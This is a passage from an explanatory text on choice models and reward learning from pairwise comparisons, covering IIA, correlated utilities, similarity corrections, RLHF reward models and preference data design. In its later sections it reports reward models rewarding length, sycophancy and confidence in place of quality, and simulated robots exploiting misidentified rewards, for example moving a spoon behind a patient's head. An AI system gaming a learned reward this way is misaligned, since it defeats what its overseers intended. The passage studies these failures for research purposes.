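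This is hard to avoid within Luce's model. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) points out that Luce's is the only random utility model that satisfies IIA, and cites a 2016 paper by Benson and colleagues that found many real data sets violate IIA.

### What copies do to pairwise choices

A pair has no third option, so pairwise choices can't violate IIA. If the commuter splits evenly between the car and each bus, and between the two buses, all the log odds are zero. The Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, the choices pass the cycle test, and the fitted utilities are correct. Errors arise when someone uses those utilities to predict choices from a larger menu or to decide what to put on it. A planner who relied on Luce's formula would wrongly conclude that a red bus and a blue bus serve the commuter as well as a car and a bus.

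Copies can also distort the fitted utilities themselves. Suppose each option's disturbance has a standard deviation of 1. What matters in a pairwise choice is the spread of the difference between the two disturbances, which depends on their correlation r:

spread of the difference = √(2 − 2r)

If each option's random disturbance has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two disturbances has a standard deviation of 1.41 when the options are unrelated. This falls to 0.1 for near copies whose disturbances have a correlation of 0.995, because almost anything that raises the appeal of one also raises the appeal of the other. With normal disturbances, the same small gap in utility therefore produces very different choice probabilities in the two cases.

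| Pair | True gap | Spread | Better option wins | Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copies | 0.1 | 0.1 | 84% | 1.67 |
| Unrelated options | 0.1 | 1.41 | 53% | 0.11 |

The fitted gap between the near copies is 15 times as large as the other gap. In Xing's terms, the near copies have a much higher attention multiplier, although the chooser here attends equally to everything.

This can put options in the wrong order. Take two near copies of a soup, with utilities of 0.15 and 0.05, and an unrelated curry with a utility of 0. The better soup beats the worse one 84 per cent of the time and the curry 54 per cent of the time, and the worse soup beats the curry 51 per cent of the time, so the majority favours the better option in every pair. But if the observer asks about each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the better soup a score of 0.62, the curry 0 and the worse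 soup −0.38. The worse soup ends up below the curry because it loses so reliably to its near copy.

These choices fail the cycle test, since the log odds around the loop add up to 1.55. An observer would know that something was wrong, but she couldn't tell from the failure alone whether the cause was correlated disturbances or uneven attention.

### Why pairs cannot fix the correlations

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that pairwise choices are not enough to recover both the utilities and the correlations in the correlated probit model, in which the disturbances are normal and can have any correlations. With three or more options, whatever the true utilities and correlations are, infinitely many other combinations produce exactly the same pairwise probabilities. This holds even after one fixes the zero point and the scale.

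Thurstone faced a similar shortage of equations in 1927. Here, three options leave four unknowns (two utility gaps and three spreads, minus one because the scale is arbitrary), but the three pairs give only three probabilities.

The clearest case is when all the options have equal average utility. Each option then wins half of its comparisons whatever the correlations are, so the pairwise data contain no information about the correlations. A choice among three options does depend on them. The table shows this for a car and two buses with equal average utilities and equal noise, as the correlation between the buses varies.

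| Correlation between the buses | Each pair | Car chosen from all three | Each bus chosen from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 28% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

### What choices among three options add

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices, in which a person picks her favourite of three options, supply what is missing. Their proof goes roughly as follows:

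1. Combine the choices from threes with the choices from pairs. The probability that someone ranks A first, B second and C third is the probability that B beats C, minus the probability that B is the best of the three. This gives the probability of every full ranking.
2. From each pair, work out the utility gap divided by the spread of the difference.
3. Find how often one option loses to both of the others. For given results from step 2, this probability rises steadily with the correlation between the two differences in utility, so it determines that correlation.
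4. The difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. This fixes the relative sizes of the spreads, and therefore of the utility gaps.
5. With more than three options, use the pairs that different triples share to put all the triples on one scale.

The result is unique up to the usual changes of zero and scale. A mood that raises the utility of every option by the same amount on a given day also can't be detected, however large the menu, because it doesn't affect any choice.

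Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give a method that estimates the correlations from rankings of three options at a time. The number of rankings needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows roughly with the square of the number of options and the inverse square of the permitted error, so doubling the options or halving the error requires about four times as much data. They prove that no method can do much better in either respect, because every pair has to appear in enough of the triples.

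The guarantee depends far more steeply on γ, the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. The required sample size grows as γ to the power −24, so halving γ multiplies it by almost 17 million. The paper's lower bound doesn't show that this growth is unavoidable, so the exponent may reflect the proof technique more than the difficulty of the problem. But the theorem gives no practical sample size when options differ a lot in quality, because some rankings then hardly ever occur.

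### How much the correlations help with real data

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the idea on ratings of jokes and films and on rankings of sushi. They took six items that one person had rated or ranked, gave the model her ranking of four of them, and used it to predict which of the other two she preferred. The disturbances in this test are differences between people. If people who like one film also tend to like its sequel, her opinion of the film helps predict her opinion of the sequel.

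On simulated data with equal average utilities and strong correlations, the probit model trained on triples predicted 79 per cent of choices correctly. The same model trained on pairs predicted 50 per cent, no better than chance. The pairwise version also estimated correlations in simulated data that had none, and its estimates could depend on the fit's starting values, as one would expect when the data do not determine the estimates.

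The results on real data were less dramatic. Training on triples raised the probit model's accuracy by between one and five percentage points over training on pairs. However, the logit model, which ignores correlations, did about as well as the probit trained on triples. The probit's largest lead was two points, on a set of sushi that everyone had ranked in full. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that average popularity matters a great deal in these data sets, so modelling correlations adds less. The probit trained on pairs usually did worse than the logit, so trying to learn correlations from pairs tended to lower accuracy.

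The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. Fatty tuna was the best single item under every model. For a menu of two, the logit model's choice was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. The probit model trained on triples paired sea urchin with one of the tunas, because opinions of sea urchin vary widely and people who dislike tuna tend to like it. With two or three items, more people found their favourites on the probit model's menus. As in the bus planner's problem, a second item helps mainly the people whom the first one fails to please.

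### A different explanation of the same choices

Data from three options can also support a quite different account of the chooser. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, describe a person who deliberates with probability α and then takes the best option on the menu. The rest of the time she picks on impulse according to Luce's formula, with a weight w for each option that may reflect how familiar or eye-catching it is:

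P(x from S) = (1 − α) × w(x) / (total weight of S) + α if x is the best option in S

Suppose a person's best option is A, her second-best is B and her worst is C, but her impulsive weights for them are 1, 3 and 3. She deliberates 20 per cent of the time. The numbers come from an example by Masatlioglu and Vu.

| Menu | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40% | 60% | |
| A and C | 40% | | 60% |
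| B and C | | 60% | 40% |
| All three | 31% | 34% | 34% |

A is never her most frequent choice, and an observer who had only the pairs would rank it last. But when C joins A and B, the odds of A against B rise from 0.67 to 0.92, whereas IIA would keep them at 0.67. In this model an extra option takes some impulsive choices from A, the best option, but no deliberate ones, so A's odds against any other option always improve. Adding the best option also improves the odds of the worst option against the middle one. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that the whole ranking can be recovered from these changes, and that choices from pairs and triples then determine α and the weights. If a fourth option with a weight of 3 joins the menu, A becomes the most popular in the model, with 28 per cent against 24 for each of the others.

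But the conclusion that A is best depends on the model. People with fixed rankings who never make mistakes could produce the same percentages, and A would then just be the favourite of 31 per cent of them. If B and C were near copies, adding C would take more from B than from A, which would also raise A's odds against B.

Masatlioglu and Vu say their model can accommodate the bus example. If the car is the better option and the commuter deliberates a quarter of the time, adding a blue bus lowers the car's share from 50 to 40 per cent instead of 33. But their formula contains no measure of similarity, so a train with the same impulsive weight as the blue bus would lower the car's share by just as much.

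The model reportedly fitted one set of experimental choices between rewards at different times better than logit and two versions of probit did, but it can't account for cases where adding a new option makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Cognitive models of context effects try to explain those cases.

### Correcting for similarity directly

An observer who can measure how similar the options are can correct for copies without estimating any correlations from choices. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) does this for robots that infer what a person wants from how she moves the robot's arm or travels from one place to another. The options are movement paths, or trajectories, which form a continuum, so almost every option has near copies. As a result, the usual Boltzmann model, which is Luce's formula applied to rewards, can predict that people will pass an obstacle on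 the right merely because there are more ways of doing so.

Their correction, called LESS, divides each option's weight by its total similarity to everything on the menu:

P(x) is proportional to e^(reward of x) / (sum of the similarities between x and every option, including x itself)

In the commuter example, identical options have a similarity of 1 and unrelated options have a similarity of 0. Dividing the car's weight by 1 and each bus's weight by 2 gives the correct shares, a half for the car and a quarter for each bus. If the buses had a similarity of only 0.8, the car would get 47 per cent.

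Bobu and colleagues adapted their model from the attribute rule of Gul and colleagues, in which a person first chooses an attribute, such as "goes by bus", and then chooses among the options that have it. They replaced the yes-or-no attributes with a measure of similarity between two trajectories, which decreases as their features become more different. A bandwidth sets how quickly the similarity decreases, and they fit it to the spread of the available trajectories.

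They tested the model on people by showing them routes across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw an equally short route on each side, plus a bad route through the obstacle as a check on attention, and 47.5 per cent went left. Another group of 37 saw two more equally short routes on the right. If the extra routes made no difference, 47.5 per cent would still have gone left. Under the Boltzmann model, 23 per cent would have, but the actual figure was 41 per cent.

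This counts clearly against the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05), but with 37 people the margin of error is about 16 points either way. The result is consistent with either a full or a partial correction for similarity. People also favoured one of the three routes on the right, which neither model predicted.

### Drawing conclusions from a demonstration

Similar options also affect how much an observer learns from a single choice. Suppose someone moves the robot's arm along a path that has many near copies. The Boltzmann model gives each of these paths a low probability, even if it suits her perfectly, so the robot learns too little from her choice. If her path has few near copies, the robot learns too much. LESS reduces both effects.

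In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each kind of chooser, Bobu and colleagues found, as one would expect, that whichever model the simulated person followed, LESS or Boltzmann, recovered the reward better than the other. The case for using LESS therefore rests on the evidence about real people. LESS kept its advantage when the robot didn't know about two of the features that made routes similar, but the simulated choices in that test all came from LESS.

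Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Depending on the task, the arm had to stay close to the table, away from a laptop or away from the person. Nobody knew the true rewards, so the researchers measured consistency instead of accuracy. A robot can't consider every possible path, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample of paths. The researchers drew ten samples of each size and checked how much the robot's conclusions varied.

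For the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but this advantage disappeared with 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend, though the third task did not, perhaps because its demonstrations were more ambiguous.

When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 demonstrations for a task, the Boltzmann model became the more consistent of the two. Their explanation is that at least one of the 12 is likely to fall where there are few similar paths, and the Boltzmann model gives that one so much weight that it determines the answer every time. This consistency is not evidence of accuracy, since that demonstration may be the least typical. They say they can't tell which model was more accurate here.

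LESS also needs the right features. A robot that compares recipes by their ingredients may treat two as near copies when the person eating them considers them quite different dishes. The features may also overlap with one another.

### Copies in the training of language models

A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so copies are common in its training. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) have the copy problem because they use Luce's formula. Under the formula, adding the answer "feline" to "dog" and "cat" lowers the share of "dog", just as adding the blue bus lowers the car's share.

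The most common procedure fits a reward model to pairwise choices and then trains the language model to score highly on it. In their tests, this procedure ranked the answers correctly when people chose between two answers but failed when they chose among three or more.

Suppose 60 per cent of people like one kind of answer and 40 per cent like another, and nobody cares about differences within a kind. A menu has two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The popular answers split their supporters and get 30 per cent each, while the remaining answer gets 40 per cent. A reward model that uses Luce's formula therefore gives the less popular kind a higher reward, by log(4/3), or 0.29. If the menu had one answer of each kind, the popular kind's reward would be higher by log(3/2), or 0.41.

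Xu and colleagues show that the less popular kind gets the higher reward if the share of people who prefer the popular kind is smaller than that kind's average share of the answers on mixed menus. If the language model writes the popular kind 80 per cent of the time, that kind makes up 66 per cent of the answers on mixed menus of four, so a 60 per cent majority loses. On a mixed pair, its share is always one half, so any majority wins. A language model that tends to write what most people like makes the problem worse, because it supplies more copies to split the vote.

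They also demonstrated the effect with a real reward model, using answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4, simulating annotators, preferred the informative answers about 70 per cent of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of tests. After training on menus with one short answer and three informative ones, it did worse than guessing and tended to score the short answers higher. The three informative answers on those menus split 70 per cent of the votes, so each gets about 23 per cent, while the short one gets 30. The experiment used one question and no human annotators, but the arithmetic would be the same for people who split this way.

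Two other training methods fail even on pairs. One, inclusive learning, has no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model until the ratio of its probabilities for two answers matches the ratio of people's choices. If 60 per cent of people prefer the first of two ideas, each phrasing of it should be 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the second. With ten phrasings of each, the model expresses the first idea 60 per cent of the time, as intended. If the second idea has 100 phrasings instead, the figure drops to 13 per cent. Xu and colleagues suggest that this would favour long answers, since they can be written in more ways than short ones.

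They mention splitting a choice from a larger menu into pairs as a possible remedy, but warn that this may have its own flaws. In the example with three answers, the obvious method is to count the chosen answer as beating each of the others. This doesn't help, because the less popular answer then beats each popular one 40 times for every 30 times it loses, which produces the same wrong ranking. Asking people to rank all three answers would work, because 60 per cent of them would place both popular answers above the less popular one.

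This is compatible with the recommendation by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues to collect choices among three options. The extra information in those choices is about correlations, which a model can use if it allows for them, but which cause errors in the estimated utilities if the model assumes IIA.

### When a third option changes the trained model's answer

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) used only pairwise data to test a related property, the voting-theory version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that a group's choice between two options depend only on how each member ranks those two. It constrains how people's rankings are combined, not how one person's choice probabilities vary with the menu.

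Researchers simulated a population in which three fifths of people prefer blue to red, and used 2,048 pairwise choices to train a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name its favourite colour. When the only options were red and blue, the model trained by standard RLHF almost always answered blue. The researchers then added green. Two fifths of the population ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three fifths ranked them blue, red, green. Preferences between red and blue were unchanged, but the trained model now almost always answered red.

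When all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total number of wins. Red wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with blue and all of its comparisons with green. Blue wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. Red therefore averages 70 per cent and blue 60, so the model ranks red above blue even though blue wins most of their direct comparisons.

In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' example, everyone in the population ranks green immediately below red, where a slightly worse copy of red would be, although the paper presents green as an irrelevant colour rather than a copy. Red gains from green in the same way that the better soup gains from the worse one. It beats a close neighbour so reliably that the fit overstates its advantage over the other options. Copies can therefore change which option comes first even when people only choose between two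 at a time.

As an alternative, they propose training the model towards a maximal lottery, a random choice of answer that does at least as well as any other in majority votes. If one answer beats every other head to head, the lottery always picks it. A model trained this way answered blue whether or not green was an option. Red no longer benefits from its large margin over green, but it also doesn't benefit from being nobody's last choice, even though blue is the last choice of two people in five.

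## Redundancy among features and comparisons

An observer who has estimated the utilities of three recipes still knows nothing about a fourth. To judge options that nobody has compared, she can describe each option by its features and give each feature a weight. For chatbot answers with two features,

utility = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length

If choices follow Bradley–Terry with β = 1, the log odds of choosing one answer over another are w₁ times the difference in accuracy plus w₂ times the difference in length. These two weights give a utility for every possible answer. But features, like options, can be near copies of one another, and many different weights may then fit the same choices.

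### Two features that rise together

Suppose that whenever one answer in a pair is more accurate than the other, it is also longer by the same number of units. If both differences are d, the log odds of choosing the first answer are (w₁ + w₂) × d, where w₁ is the weight on accuracy and w₂ the weight on length, so the choices depend only on the sum of the weights. With weights (1, 0) the person cares only about accuracy, with (0.5, 0.5) she also likes long answers, and with (2, −1) she dislikes them. The observer can't tell these apart, because each pair of weights sums to 1. The table gives the probability that the person chooses the first answer.

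| The first answer is | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate by 1, longer by 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| More accurate by 1, equally long | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Equally accurate, longer by 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| More accurate by 1, shorter by 2 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.98 |

Although the data contain only pairs like the one in the top row, a fitting program may still return a single answer. For instance, many programs penalise the sum of the squared weights, which favours (0.5, 0.5) over any other weights with the same sum, whatever the chooser's actual preferences.

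In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state the general requirement that every combination of the relevant features must have some chance of appearing. Their example is questions about work, which tend to get formal answers. If the answers are always formal, no analysis can separate the effect of topic from the effect of tone.

If the correlation is 0.95 instead of 1, more data help, but slowly. Correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by about

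1 / (1 − 0.95²) = 10.3

This factor is exact for ordinary linear regression and a good approximation here when choices are not too lopsided. Suppose both differences have a standard deviation of 1 and the observer has 1,000 comparisons. The standard error of each weight is about 0.06 if the features are uncorrelated and 0.20 if their correlation is 0.95. In the correlated case, the sum of the weights has a standard error of only 0.06, so she can predict choices well as long as accuracy and length keep rising together.

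Comparisons cannot reveal the weight of a feature that is equal in both options of every pair, because the weight multiplies a difference of zero. If none of the recipes in a survey contains peanuts, a taster with a peanut allergy may choose just like one without. Similarly, people usually compare two answers to the same question, so anything the question adds equally to both utilities cancels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a question can still matter by changing the value of other features. For example, the best length for a summary is shorter than the best length for a story.

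### Predicting choices without recovering the weights

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) separate two aims in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*: predicting which of two new options has the higher utility, when the new pairs come from the same source as the old ones, and estimating the weights. They assume that the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1.

When the chooser never errs, prediction is easy, and the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features divided by the permitted rate of prediction errors. But recovering the weights can be impossible. Ge and colleagues prove this with data in which one option in every pair is higher on every feature. That option wins whatever the weights are, so the observer can predict every choice correctly and learn nothing about the weights. This can happen even when the features aren't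 perfectly correlated.

An observer can learn more from a chooser whose errors follow a known pattern than from one who makes no errors. Suppose one answer scores 3 points higher than another on accuracy and 1 point higher on length. An error-free chooser picks it whether her weights on accuracy and length are (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). Under Bradley–Terry, she picks it 95 per cent of the time with the first weights and 88 per cent with the second, so enough choices will distinguish the two sets of weights.

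For Bradley–Terry and some related error models, the upper bound on the error in the weights shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. Ge and colleagues note that this requires the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the feature differences to stay above some fixed positive value. This eigenvalue is the variance along the combination of features that varies least. If the differences in two features each have a variance of 1, it is 1 when they are uncorrelated, 0.05 when their correlation is 0.95, and 0 when they are perfectly correlated. It is also 0 if some feature never differs within a pair.

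Noise makes the easier aim, predicting the better option, harder to achieve. If every pair is nearly tied, each choice is close to a coin toss, and Ge and colleagues argue that the number of comparisons needed for prediction can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They regain an efficient guarantee by restricting the distribution of options so that near ties are not too common.

### Causal confusion

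Wrong weights do the most damage when someone uses them to search for better options, because the search can lead to options where the features are no longer correlated. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Causal confusion here means that a learned reward depends on a feature that is only correlated with what the person wants.

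The experiments used tasks with a known true reward, which was used to generate 52,326 comparisons for each task. A neural network learned to predict the reward from these comparisons, and a robot then learned to maximise the predicted reward. The table compares these robots with robots trained on the true reward.

| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
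|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward was higher for the failing robots than for the successful ones, so the problem was the reward, not the robots' training. In the feeding task, nearly all the example movements approached the mouth from the front. Distance to the mouth and front-to-back position therefore decreased together, and the network rewarded position rather than distance. The robot learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with success in the examples, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin at speeds far beyond any in the data.

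Removing irrelevant features from the network's input greatly improved reaching. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the network also needed. Hiding a relevant feature also hurt performance. In one version of the feeding task, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent when the network couldn't observe the food, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling its contents.

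Accuracy on held-out comparisons did little to reveal these problems. Some networks with 99.5 per cent accuracy produced worse robots than networks with 98.5 per cent. The held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so accuracy on them measured how well the network predicted similar comparisons, not whether it had recovered the reward.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots had to handle the larger of two cubes. Size and colour were perfectly correlated during training, because within each task the larger cube always had the same colour. In the pick-up task, a Bradley–Terry model predicted 98 per cent of choices correctly, but only 54 per cent after the colours were swapped. When the model worked from camera images, its accuracy after the swap was 17 per cent, which means that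 it mostly followed colour.

They then attached a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger", and trained the model to explain the choice by whatever matched the reason. With picking and placing trained together, accuracy after the swap rose from 60 to 82 per cent for picking and from 82 to 94 per cent for placing. Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped the standard model, but with reasons, accuracy for picking reached 91 per cent. The simulation supplied all the reasons, and they were always true, so people's own explanations might help less.

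### Length and style in language models

Length is the usual example in language model training. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the answers annotators choose tend to be longer than those they reject, and reward models learn length as a stand-in for quality. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many reward models do little better than chance in hard cases that control for style.

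One remedy is to add comparisons in which one feature changes without the other. A tie between two equally accurate answers of different lengths fits the weights (1, 0) but not (0.5, 0.5) or (2, −1). *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes several methods that train on many such ties, and proposes choosing the ones that would most reduce a model's reliance on the unwanted feature. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead separates the parts of a model's internal representation that should affect the reward from the rest, and reports that this makes the reward much less sensitive to length and to sycophantic phrasing.

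Correcting a model's reliance on one feature can shift the weight to another. If longer responses tend to be worded more confidently, a model that is prevented from rewarding length can reward confidence instead and make nearly the same predictions. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this shift is typical, and that sycophancy and expressed confidence are the most likely substitutes for length.

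Correcting for length also requires someone to decide that length is irrelevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators favoured the longer answer. A developer who labels equally accurate answers as ties adds a value judgement that the original choices did not contain.

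Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that when people write their own questions, the topics they ask about can be correlated with their preferences. Medical experts, for example, ask about specialised topics, get answers full of jargon, and may like jargon more than other people do. A model trained on their choices could wrongly predict that everyone wants jargon in answers to such questions. Assigning questions to people at random would remove this correlation.

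### What the scores mean when nobody compared the answers

The way a developer builds the data also affects what the fitted scores mean. Pukdee and colleagues identify a way of building data that satisfies the Bradley–Terry model automatically. The developer draws the preferred answer from one distribution, p₊, and independently draws the rejected answer from another, p₋. The score of an answer y is then

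score of y = log [ p₊(y) / p₋(y) ] + constant

For two answers y and z, the data contain y as preferred and z as rejected with probability p₊(y) × p₋(z), and the reverse with probability p₊(z) × p₋(y). Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds that y is preferred to z, and the logarithm of those odds is the difference between their scores.

For example, a developer might label a strong model's answers as preferred and a weak model's as rejected, without asking anyone to compare them. Suppose the strong model ends 60 per cent of its answers with a summary and the weak model 20 per cent, and their answers are otherwise alike. The strong model is then three times as likely as the weak one to include a summary and half as likely to omit one, so a summary adds log 6, or 1.79, to an answer's fitted score, even if no reader cares about summaries. Bradley–Terry fits these data perfectly,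 so no test of its fit would expose the problem.

Pukdee and colleagues warn that this result assumes independence, which fails when, for example, someone writes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry form may also be wrong in such cases.

### Margin and connectivity

In Pukdee and colleagues' analysis, the amount of data a Bradley–Terry fit needs depends partly on the margin, which is the difference between two options' true scores. The fit orders the two options correctly if the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin.

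Connectivity controls how large that error can be. It compares how much two score functions disagree on the pairs in the data with how much they disagree on the options that matter later, and equals the smallest ratio of the first to the second among all score functions the fit could return. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (2, −1) agree on every pair in which accuracy and length rise by the same amount. If the data contain only such pairs and accuracy and length vary separately in later answers, connectivity is zero. For weighted features in general, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue in Ge and colleagues' result. For a plain list of options, it measures how well the comparisons link the options, which extends Bradley's requirement that they be connected.

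Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets, then tested all the models on general-purpose questions from UltraFeedback, one of the four. Another reward model supplied the correct answers for the test.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
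| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but gives higher accuracy than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrate on safety and have much lower connectivity to the test questions. This fits the theory, but four data sets are weak evidence for it. PKU-SafeRLHF gives slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. UltraFeedback also had the advantage that its training and test questions were of the same kind.

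### Best-of-N data

Developers often generate N answers to a question, label the best one as preferred, and pair it with another as rejected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley–Terry fit recovers from such data when the judge never errs. The result is simplest if the rejected answer is a separate random draw from the same language model. Let F be the share of the model's answers that are no better than a given one. If each individual answer is rare, the log-ratio formula gives approximately

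score = (N − 1) × log F + constant

Suppose answers A, B and C are at least as good as 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the model's answers.

| Candidates per question | Fitted gap between A and B | Fitted gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 11.3 |

The fit ranks the answers correctly, but the gaps between their scores depend only on N and on where each answer ranks among the model's answers. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 therefore give the same scores as 100, 1 and 0. If the model wrote more answers between A and B in quality, the fitted gap between A and B would widen, even if the extra answers were all rephrasings of one another.

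The judge in this example makes no mistakes. Its choices look inconsistent because the separately drawn "rejected" answer is sometimes better than the "preferred" one. In practice, developers usually take the rejected answer from the same batch of N, so the preferred answer always wins. No finite scores fit such data best, because widening every gap between scores always improves the fit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the developer limits the size of the scores, the result approaches the one for separate draws as N grows.

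A larger N widens the margins but reduces connectivity. With many candidates, the preferred answer is nearly always one of the best, so the data contain few comparisons between middling answers. In simulations, a large N gave better accuracy when comparisons were scarce, but with 131,072 comparisons, choosing the best of two beat choosing the best of eight by up to ten percentage points.

A test with real prompts supported only part of this. A large N again helped when comparisons were scarce, but a small N never overtook it. A small N did need less generated text to reach the same accuracy. Choosing the best of two answers in 8,192 comparisons was as accurate as choosing the best of 16 in 2,048, and it needed half as many answers. A reward model judged all of these answers, so the tests don't account for people getting tired or making more mistakes when comparing 16 answers.

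### Choosing informative comparisons

An observer who can choose what to ask can avoid correlated features. Suppose the weights are w for accuracy and 1 − w for length, and the person doesn't err. The observer first offers an answer that is 1 unit more accurate against one that is 1 unit longer. If the person takes the more accurate answer, w is at least 0.5. Next the observer offers 1 extra unit of accuracy against 3 extra units of length, which are equally good if w is 0.75. Each choice halves the remaining range for w, so ten choices narrow it to a width of about 0.001.

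Ge and colleagues extend this method to any number of features and prove that the number of questions it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. To handle errors in the person's answers, they repeat each question many times and follow the majority. An even split means that the two options are nearly equal in utility. With Bradley–Terry errors, making the estimate ten times as precise takes about 100 times as many repetitions of each question.

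The method requires options with whatever features the observer specifies. That may be feasible for chatbot answers, which one can pad or shorten, but less so for recipes or houses. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, avoid this problem by asking about imagined outcomes. They draw each feature's value independently from its plausible range, which removes the correlations that real outcomes would have. For a pandemic policy, a question might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules.

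In the version for choosers who never err, the program picks the pair on which the remaining candidate weights disagree most. It finds the largest and smallest utility differences that any candidate gives the pair. If these have opposite signs, the candidates disagree about which option is better, and the pair's score is the largest difference minus the smallest. Otherwise the pair scores zero.

With the candidates (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1), a pair in which one answer is more accurate by 1 and longer by 1 scores zero, because all three candidates give a difference of 1. If one answer is more accurate by 1 and shorter by 2, the differences are 1, −0.5 and 4, so the pair scores 4.5.

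The program presents only pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect to be easier to compare. In three simulated tasks, the method needed about as many comparisons as one that learned from real outcomes. The choices came from a known reward function or a language model, so it is still unknown whether people can judge imagined outcomes as reliably, especially impossible ones.

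### Repeated labels are not independent evidence

Taking a majority over many repetitions works only if each repetition adds new information. A person who remembers her first answer may repeat it. Different annotators may follow the same misleading guideline, and repeated calls to one language model share whatever biases it has.

If every two labels have the same correlation ρ, then n labels are worth as much as

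n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For 100 labels with a correlation of 0.1, this is 100 / 10.9, or about nine. Such a small correlation matters because each label is correlated with 99 others. Independent errors tend to cancel in an average, but shared errors don't.

Suppose 60 of the 100 labels favour answer A. If the labels are independent, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and the majority is reasonable evidence that A is the more popular answer. If the correlation between labels is 0.1, the standard error is about 16 points, so an evenly divided population would often produce a majority this large. More labels of the same kind would hardly help, because even a million give no more information than ten independent ones.

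Counting the pairs in a ranking also overstates how much information it contains. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs but has only 24 possible outcomes, while six separate choices have 64. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, A must rank above C, so that pair adds no information.

Spreading the labels across more people helps if the correlation is between labels from the same person. Ten labels from each of ten people are then worth about 53 independent ones, while one label from each of 100 people gives the full 100. This applies when the observer wants to know what people in general prefer. If she wants to know what one taster likes, she is trying to measure that taster's lasting preferences. Only passing influences shared by several answers, such as the taster's mood that day, then make repeated answers less informative, so she would do better to ask on different days.

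## How far a wrong model of the chooser misleads

No choice model describes a real person exactly, so an observer has to hope that a nearly right model gives a nearly right utility.

Suppose a taster follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, except that she presses the wrong key in one choice out of a hundred. Her choice probabilities are always within one percentage point of the model's. The table shows what an observer infers when ignoring these slips and estimating the utility gap between each pair of options only from the taster's choices between those two.

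| True gap | Probability without slips | Probability with slips | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.726 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.873 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 4.08 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.990 | 4.59 |

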